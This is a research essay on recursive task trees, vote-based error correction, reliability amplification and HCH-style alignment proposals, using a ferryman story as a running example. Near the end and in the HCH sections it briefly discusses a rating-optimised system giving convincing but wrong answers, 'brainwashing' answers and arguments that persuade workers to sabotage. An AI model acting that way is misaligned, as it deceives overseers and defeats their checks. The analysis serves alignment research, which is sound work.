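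For each move, they collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls agree, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

They used k = 3, and the system made no mistakes. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what they found for short responses, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run for k = 3 and a 35% chance for k = 2. The run took at least 3.1 million calls, but few more, because only disputed moves need more than three votes.

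When each call does one step of an s-step task, the required k grows with ln s and the expected cost with s ln s. The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because long sequences of moves rarely match exactly.

Some errors were still correlated. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When they kept these responses, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

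The puzzle is a much easier case than reading a novel. Each move has one right answer, short enough for a program to compare, whereas nobody can write the right report for each chunk of a novel without first deciding what matters. The position contains everything the next call needs, so no information can be lost between steps. The strategy is also known in advance, so the team could measure the error rate on sample moves before paying for the full run.

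Meyerson and colleagues leave tasks that require new ideas to future work. They have tried a version in which some models propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. They describe early results on multiplying large numbers as promising.

### Why is voting harder for a story?

Three accurate 100-word reports on chunk 7 will almost never match word for word, so it is hard to choose among them by vote. *DIANOIA* (2026) describes the same problem with computer code, where taking five samples and voting raised the score on one set of programming tasks by only 2 points.

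A model can judge which reports agree in substance, but it can make mistakes, as von Neumann's faulty vote counter does. If the judge errs 1% of the time, the error rate at each node is 1.03% after a vote of three. The 85-node tree then counts the crossings correctly 42% of the time, slightly less often than with one worker per node and no voting.

Splitting the report into short questions with fixed answers, such as "How many crossings?", avoids this problem, but someone has to know the questions in advance.

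*Shared misreadings* are a bigger limit. For example, all three workers on chunk 38 may think the doctor's watch is Osk's. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from mistakes that every voter at a node shares. Three votes remove nearly all of the other half, but the tree still counts the crossings correctly only 65% of the time, because the chance that all 85 nodes avoid a shared mistake is 0.995⁸⁵. Even a thousand votes per node would not improve on that.

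Measured correlations between models' errors are often far from zero. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured them between open models from different families and calculated their effect on voting when each voter is right 80% of the time. Even with an unlimited number of voters, between 21% and 90% of the original error would remain, so the error rate would fall from 20% to between 4% and 18%.

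Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models used as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

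Reasoning before answering makes mistakes rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning on and off. With Qwen3-8B on hard science questions, two wrong answers to the same question agreed 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without. Giving more weight to confident votes didn't help, as none of 280 combinations of method, model and test beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

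Voting makes errors more likely when the most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect on hard science questions. If 60% of readers believe Osk's excuse about the river, a majority of three readers will believe it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine will believe it 73% of the time.

Finally, voting cannot restore a detail that every report left out, and a majority rule can remove details that some reports kept. Suppose each of three readers of chunk 7 independently has a 20% chance of mentioning the cracked green watch. A majority rule would keep the watch only 10% of the time. Pooling everything in the three reports would keep it 49% of the time, but would also keep every invented detail and make the text three times as long.

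Voting makes even less sense among workers who read different chunks, since most chunks contain nothing relevant to most questions. In Tree of Agents, Yu and colleagues tell each agent to focus on the others that report relevant evidence, even if most report none.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, a kind of vote that doesn't require matching answers. It combines several copies of a worker into one that fails less often. He was concerned that amplification makes a worker more capable but less reliable, because the final answer depends on many copies, each of which might fail.

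In his basic scheme, three copies discuss the task and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails with a small probability ε, the probability that exactly one of the three fails is about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would choose the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about ε. The scheme therefore helps only if good copies can recognise good proposals better than chance.

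Even modest skill at choosing among proposals reduces errors. If ε is 1% and a single bad proposal wins 10% of the time, each node fails about 0.3% of the time, and the 85-node tree succeeds 76% of the time instead of 43%.

Christiano sets out several requirements. The good copies must be able to agree on one of many acceptable answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which is which, the failure rate stays at 1%. In a task with several steps, they also need a shared plan that any of them can continue, because otherwise the whole task depends on the copy whose first step was chosen. A bad copy must not be much more capable than the others, or it could persuade them or propose something whose flaws they can't see. Arguing also leaves the copies less time for the task.

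The scheme also assumes that failures are rare on every input. If a particular question misleads most copies, they will approve one another's mistake, as with Osk's excuse.

Whether repeated rounds improve reliability depends on the starting error rate. In the best case, the discussion reduces a node's error rate from ε to about 3ε². If all 85 nodes in the tree matter, the error rate of the tree's answer is about 85 times that, or 255ε². If a new model learns to copy the tree's answers and the next round uses that model at every node, an error rate of 1% rises to 2.6% after one round, while an error rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03%. The error rate falls only if it starts below about 0.4%.

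*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of such networks. Its main results exclude debates between models because the models' messages can be both persuasive and wrong.

### Reopening the text

Letting a merging node reopen the text gives it new information, which extra voters can't do because they read the same reports. In the tree with b = 4, if each of the 21 merging nodes rereads one 600-word chunk, the total reading rises from 46,800 words to 59,400. This increase is far smaller than the one from taking three votes at every node.

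Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested something similar on legal documents. (This is a third Zhang, unconnected with the whole-book tests or the recursive models.) They changed figures in some of the documents to create 73 contradictions, such as two different revenues for the same company and year. Three models then had to write reports on problems in the documents, each spending about the same amount of money under three arrangements:

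| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Both figures reached the lead agent | Report flagged the contradiction correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Workers read, lead sees only their reports | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |
| Lead may read, delegate or both | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |

The second arrangement is close to a story tree with one level of merging. Its workers read more than the single agent did, but their reports often left out one of the two figures. When the same worker had read both figures, the final report flagged 34.2% of the contradictions, compared with 22.5% for the single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read the two figures, it flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. The two watches in the ferryman's story are split between workers in this way.

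The third arrangement did best, but that doesn't prove that occasional checks are enough. With two of the three models, the lead did nearly all the reading itself when it could choose. Claude Haiku 5.5 always used workers, and its score rose from 17.8% to 30.1% when the lead could also read. Fewer than half of the pairs of conflicting figures that reached the lead led to a correct warning.

A system can also reopen the text by questioning the leaves again. *MemReread* (2026) points out that searching old notes can't recover evidence the notes left out, and that the relevance of such evidence may become clear only later. In tests by Li and colleagues, a system that could look up its earlier notes but not reread the text dropped from 82% to 73% accuracy as documents grew from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. Their system, PARSER, whose readers reread every chunk for each new question, stayed near 85%.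 Those questions usually named what to look for, but in the ferryman's story, someone has to suspect that the watch matters before asking about it.

### Attaching quotes

A quote gives the next worker some of the original text without another call to the model. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the chunk, which stops a worker from inventing evidence. Ou and Lapata's measurements, described earlier, support attaching quotes to summaries but not replacing summaries with quotes.

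A quote doesn't prevent misreading. The leaf that mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal could have quoted the request for the heroine's hand, and the next worker would probably have made the same mistake. A 20-word quote also takes up a fifth of a 100-word report.

### Revising finished reports

In most trees, a report is final once its worker sends it. Ought described an alternative in which every report can still be changed. If a worker changes one, the system marks the task above it as out of date, and another worker revises that task's report in turn. Correcting a leaf in the tree with b = 4 therefore means redoing at most three merging nodes instead of all 85 tasks, and in the binary tree it means redoing at most six.

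For example, the worker at the node for chunks 37 to 40 could send the two conflicting leaves back to their chunks instead of inventing a fall in the water. Ought left open how to choose which task to revise next and how this kind of revision relates to error correction.

Recent systems do something similar, but measurements of revision on its own are scarce. In *Long Context Scaling* (2025), a model judges after each pass whether the information gathered so far is enough. If it isn't, the system uses a list of unsolved questions to choose which chunks to reread. In an example from *Context as an Environment* (2026), an agent had to say whether a woman named Pamela had ever helped with vendors at the user's events. The agent searched the record of past conversations for evidence on both sides, found that the user had corrected an earlier claim, and checked that nothing later reversed the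 correction. This took ten steps, about 104,000 input tokens and just over two minutes.

Both the ferry node and the Pamela case start from a visible conflict, which an omission such as the missing watch doesn't create.

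## What does this mean for amplification and HCH?

The trees so far have had only a few levels. HCH has no bottom level, and each round of amplification adds roughly one more layer of workers consulting other workers. In a very deep tree, small distortions might build up until no careful person would endorse the answer. If every message has a fixed length, the workers might also run out of different questions to ask.

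### When do small distortions take over?

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked what 10 levels of people could achieve if each had a day to think and could ask 10 questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from not knowing calculus to understanding general relativity, at least with pointers, but added that most people are less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people, so even a very rare mistake would happen somewhere.

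The effect on the final answer depends on how often people pass mistakes on. Let e be the per-node error rate, as before, and let q be the chance that one false report from below makes the next node's report false too. If branches err independently, the chance wₙ that a report n levels above the leaves is false is

wₙ = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − q·wₙ₋₁)ᵇ, with w₀ = e.

When false reports are rare, this is close to e + bq·wₙ₋₁. If bq is below 1, the share of false reports levels off at about e/(1 − bq), no matter how deep the tree is. If bq is above 1, the share grows at every level until false reports are common, no matter how small e is.

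For example, if b = 4, e = 0.1%, and a false report misleads the next worker 20% of the time, about 0.5% of reports are false at any depth. If it misleads them 50% of the time, 73% of reports are false after ten levels, and the share eventually reaches 91%. With ten questions per person, as in the general relativity example, q has to stay below 10%.

The questions about the ferryman's story fit this pattern. Any wrong count makes the total number of crossings wrong, so q = 1 and errors multiply. Only one report in four matters for the question about the hymn, so q averages ¼ and bq = 1. In this borderline case, the chance of failure grows in proportion to depth.

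Nobody seems to have measured q at each level of a story tree. q probably varies with the kind of error. In RAPTOR's check, none of six minor invented details spread, but the false marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* reached every node above it.

The worst case is a falsehood that makes people repeat it. Another comment on Christiano's post gives the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes its readers into giving the same answer. HCH's definition only requires each answer to be what the person would say after seeing the other answers, so a circle of people repeating one falsehood satisfies it. Christiano agreed that if chains of questions never end, several sets of answers can fit the definition, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. One remedy from the same discussion is to require each question to be smaller than the one that led to it, under an ordering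 in which questions can't keep getting smaller forever, so that every chain ends and only one set of answers fits.

### Can a tree go wrong when everyone behaves well?

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives an example of how a tree of workers can go wrong without anyone making an obvious mistake. A worker asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. The tree is then searching for whatever scores best on a description that may be slightly wrong, and the user might hate the result. Christiano thinks workers would need more than good sense to avoid this. They would have to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and he regards that as an unsolved theoretical problem.

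Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He argues that a large group may understand something that none of its members does, and that the members' good intentions then might not carry over to the group. He compares this to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following rules. If the room orders food, the person's tastes don't affect the order. Christiano replied that his argument doesn't assume that aligned parts make an aligned whole.

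Ought describes the same difficulty and suggests turning the entire tree into data that workers can inspect piece by piece. It also notes that understanding a huge computation in small pieces may be as hard as any other complex problem, so the tree might already need the ability it is meant to gain.

Christiano also worries that a clever argument could persuade a worker in a well-meaning group to sabotage the project. Ten copies of that worker would all fall for it, so a vote wouldn't help. He proposes breaking every question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. *Universality and security amplification* gives rough numbers for this. He feels fairly safe with a set of 100 million possible questions and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. Picking one question from these sets takes about 27 and 100 bits, the information in roughly 6 and 21 random letters.

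Such short messages would make the losses described earlier much worse. Christiano accepts, for example, that translators would have to translate a French sentence without any of them seeing all of it. After enough rounds, the system might contain no knowledge of French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He hopes it could still learn to use outside expertise safely.

### Does HCH fail as bureaucracies do?

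Large organisations already divide problems among people who each see only a part, and many do it badly. A common explanation is that employees have their own aims and must follow rigid orders, neither of which would be true of copies of one well-meaning person.

Sceptics of HCH reject this explanation. They argue that most employees mean well, junior staff make many decisions themselves, and plenty of information travels upwards. A government intelligence service exists to inform a decision-maker at the top, much as HCH would, and it isn't obviously less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

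The sceptics think organisations lack good ways of dividing problems, which are rare and hard to find. People also need background knowledge to judge one another's work. A manager who can't tell an expert from a convincing fraud usually can't tell who would know the difference, and more copies of that manager won't help. It is just as hard for people lower down to fix a badly worded question from the top. In software companies, programmers may build the wrong thing even when a boss explains the entire job without dividing it.

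Defenders reply that HCH doesn't have to be efficient. It could spend over 99% of its effort on checking, which no company could afford. The person at the top could also give the whole question to many teams, who try different approaches and criticise one another, as scientists do. Each worker could carry a pointer to the original question and ask about anything ambiguous.

That pointer should prevent much of the drift in questions. If each rewording has a 2% chance of changing the meaning, a question has an 82% chance of still meaning the same thing after ten rewordings. A worker who can open the original only has to interpret it correctly once. In the ferryman's tree, a worker who was asked "How dangerous was the crossing?" could see that the real question was about Osk's motive.

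The sceptics answer that somebody has to think of these precautions. If the reply to every objection is that the person at the top would take some suitable step, the scheme relies on a long list of steps that nobody has written down. People could use the tree to write the list, but they couldn't tell whether it was complete, because if the tree left out a crucial question they didn't know about, they wouldn't notice.

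Defenders accept that the list would be incomplete, and say this is why the scheme includes a person. They expect a hand-picked team with good tools to find most of the precautions. They also concede that amplification in practice is harder to defend than HCH, because such elaborate checking isn't practical in a system that someone has to train.

Ought's experiments support the sceptics' claim that shared aims are not enough. They are weaker evidence about massive checking, because none had anywhere near the resources the defenders imagine. But redundant checks would do little to correct misreadings that copies of one person share. A team of different people would reduce this problem but not remove it.

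### What if every message has a fixed length?

Suppose every question has m bits, and a worker's response depends only on the question, not on memory or chance. Then there are at most 2ᵐ different questions.

A chain runs from a question to one of its subquestions, then to one of that subquestion's subquestions, and so on. If the chain has more than 2ᵐ questions, some question Q must appear twice. The second worker to receive Q does exactly what the first one did, and so do the workers after them. Q therefore keeps coming up, the chain never ends, and the first worker never gets an answer. So any chain that ends has at most 2ᵐ questions.

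Such a system is equivalent to a finite table with one row for each possible question. More levels may allow it to fill in more rows, but can't add new ones.

Workers can avoid loops by including a countdown in each question. No question can then appear twice in a chain, but a countdown from h takes about log₂ h of the m bits.

Any fixed message length is also too short for a long enough story, because a worker needs log₂ L bits to name one of L chunks. That is 6 bits for the ferryman's 64 chunks and 20 bits for a million.

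At 400 characters, the limit in some of Ought's experiments, these bounds are very large. Lower-case letters and spaces alone give more than 10⁵⁷² possible messages. Most are gibberish, but even if each character carried only one bit of meaningful choice, there would be about 10¹²⁰ messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People also vary in how they respond, so a repeated question need not lead to an endless loop.

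With room for only about 70 words per message, a tree will lose meaningful details, such as the cracked green watch face, long before it runs out of questions.

The bounds are much tighter with Christiano's 27 bits. Naming one of 64 chunks would use 6 bits, leaving 21 for the rest of the question. Even so, he argues that if human thinking can be rebuilt from simple questions, a finite lookup table of people's answers to them could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if used often enough. But the data would have to be stored outside the messages.

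### Strong and weak HCH

*Strong HCH* allows this by adding pointers and conversations that can continue after the first reply. *Weak HCH* has neither. With pointers, two workers can see the same words but find different text when they open the pointers. Identical messages can therefore be different questions, so the argument about endless loops fails.

Evan Hubinger worked out how much difference this makes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that the person can do any task where the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and that training produces a perfect model. The workers then imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In strong HCH, each worker sees the machine's current state, one symbol, and pointers to the tape on either side, then carries out one step and hands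 over the result. The tape can be any length, so strong HCH can solve every problem that some computer program is guaranteed to solve eventually.

In weak HCH, the workers have no pointers, so Hubinger's first proof had them copy the whole tape into every message and covered only problems that need a moderate amount of memory. In his follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a worker instead asks what state the machine was in at step i, or what was on a particular square at that step, and the next worker finds out by asking about step i − 1. A number with 100 binary digits can identify any of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so fairly short messages can describe an exponentially long computation. This fits the bound above, because Hubinger lets messages get longer as problems get larger, and each extra bit doubles the size of the table.

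These proofs assume that nobody makes a mistake. Every step has to be right, as with the count of crossings. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct result falls to 50% after about 6,900 steps.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that no physical machine could match the perfect models in the proofs, so guarantees about them might not apply to anything people build. Another replied that it is still useful to know what perfect training would produce, but criticised the assumption about what people can compute. This commenter pointed out that a person can solve small cases of a problem that is hard in theory, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is easy in theory.

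Continuing conversations also make the person's role less clear. If one assistant in the tree is more capable than the person, the person could keep asking it what to do next. The answer would then depend very little on the person's judgement.

### How much power does depth add?

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves similar results for language models. In its setup, a model can pause, start a copy of itself on a subtask with a fresh context, and get back only the answer. S is the length of the longest context any copy uses, and it must be at least the length of the input.

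| Arrangement | Problems it can solve, roughly |
|---|---|
| One context, nothing deleted | All that take time S, and none that need more than time S² |
| One context, with repeated summarising | Those that need memory S |
| Recursion to a fixed depth | Those that need memory S |
| Recursion to any depth | Those that take time exponential in S |

Fixed-depth recursion is therefore more powerful than writing everything out in one context, but no more powerful than summarising along the way. On standard assumptions, recursion with no depth limit is far more powerful than either. It may need exponentially many levels to gain that extra power, and the copies may repeat a lot of work if results aren't stored.

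"Fixed" means that the depth doesn't grow with the problem, so a tree with 2 levels and a tree with 60 both have fixed depth. We can't use the theorem to decide which would read a given story better. The paper also notes that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read, and that when an answer is hidden in a long text, the difficulty is reaching it. The result is about long reasoning, so it matters more for amplification than for story trees.

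The paper names error accumulation as a risk, because a mistake in a subtask can corrupt the final answer, especially in deep recursion. It adds that one long chain of reasoning has the same weakness. Recursion gives some protection, since each copy's intermediate work is discarded and can't confuse the rest of the computation, but a wrong answer still passes to the level above.

The experiments suggest that both effects are real. The researchers trained small models to reproduce an exact program's search through Go positions on a 4×4 board. The recursive model got the whole search right 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one context. The recursive model needed a context of at most 54 tokens, while the other model needed up to 16,356.

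On searches longer than any in training, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 38.5% and the other model's to 1.0%. We would expect a fall if every step has to be right, though the unfamiliar length may explain part of it. On searches of familiar length, the recursive model named the right winner 99.2% of the time, more often than it got the search right. A final answer with two options can be right despite mistakes in earlier steps, as with the yes/no question about the boat.

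### What can story trees tell us?

In a story tree, the workers are honest, the text doesn't change, and the experimenter knows the right answer. These conditions are favourable, so a failure is more informative than a success, but what it shows about HCH depends on its cause. If a plain tree fails because later workers can't reopen chunk 7 to find the watch, that isn't evidence against strong HCH, where they could. But strong HCH has the same problem as a plain tree when nobody suspects that a watch might matter.

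Most story trees don't include workers who try to mislead. In one variant in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a learning system produces whatever answer gets the best rating from the person who consults it. The system is then rewarded for convincing answers, whether or not they are right. Its mistakes would tend to be ones the next worker won't catch, so q could be high even if e is low. Ought's trials with a malicious expert came closest to testing this, but they didn't show that judges could reliably resist such an expert.

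Story trees also don't involve open-ended questions. A question such as how to do the most good with $100,000 has no text to split among workers, so they have to decide what to ask, when to stop and whose judgement to trust.

Training can add errors of its own, because in the method that Christiano and colleagues propose, the model may imitate imperfectly in every round. If imitation adds a 1% chance of error at each node to the 1% already there, the chance of a correct count of crossings in the 85-node tree falls from 43% to 18%. This assumes that errors are independent, but a gap in the model's training would affect every node at once.

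Wu and colleagues trained their model only on the work of single nodes, so their results don't show how much accuracy a model would lose by learning to give the root's answer in one step. Current models can read a whole novel, so researchers could test this by training one on a tree's final answers and comparing its accuracy with the tree's.
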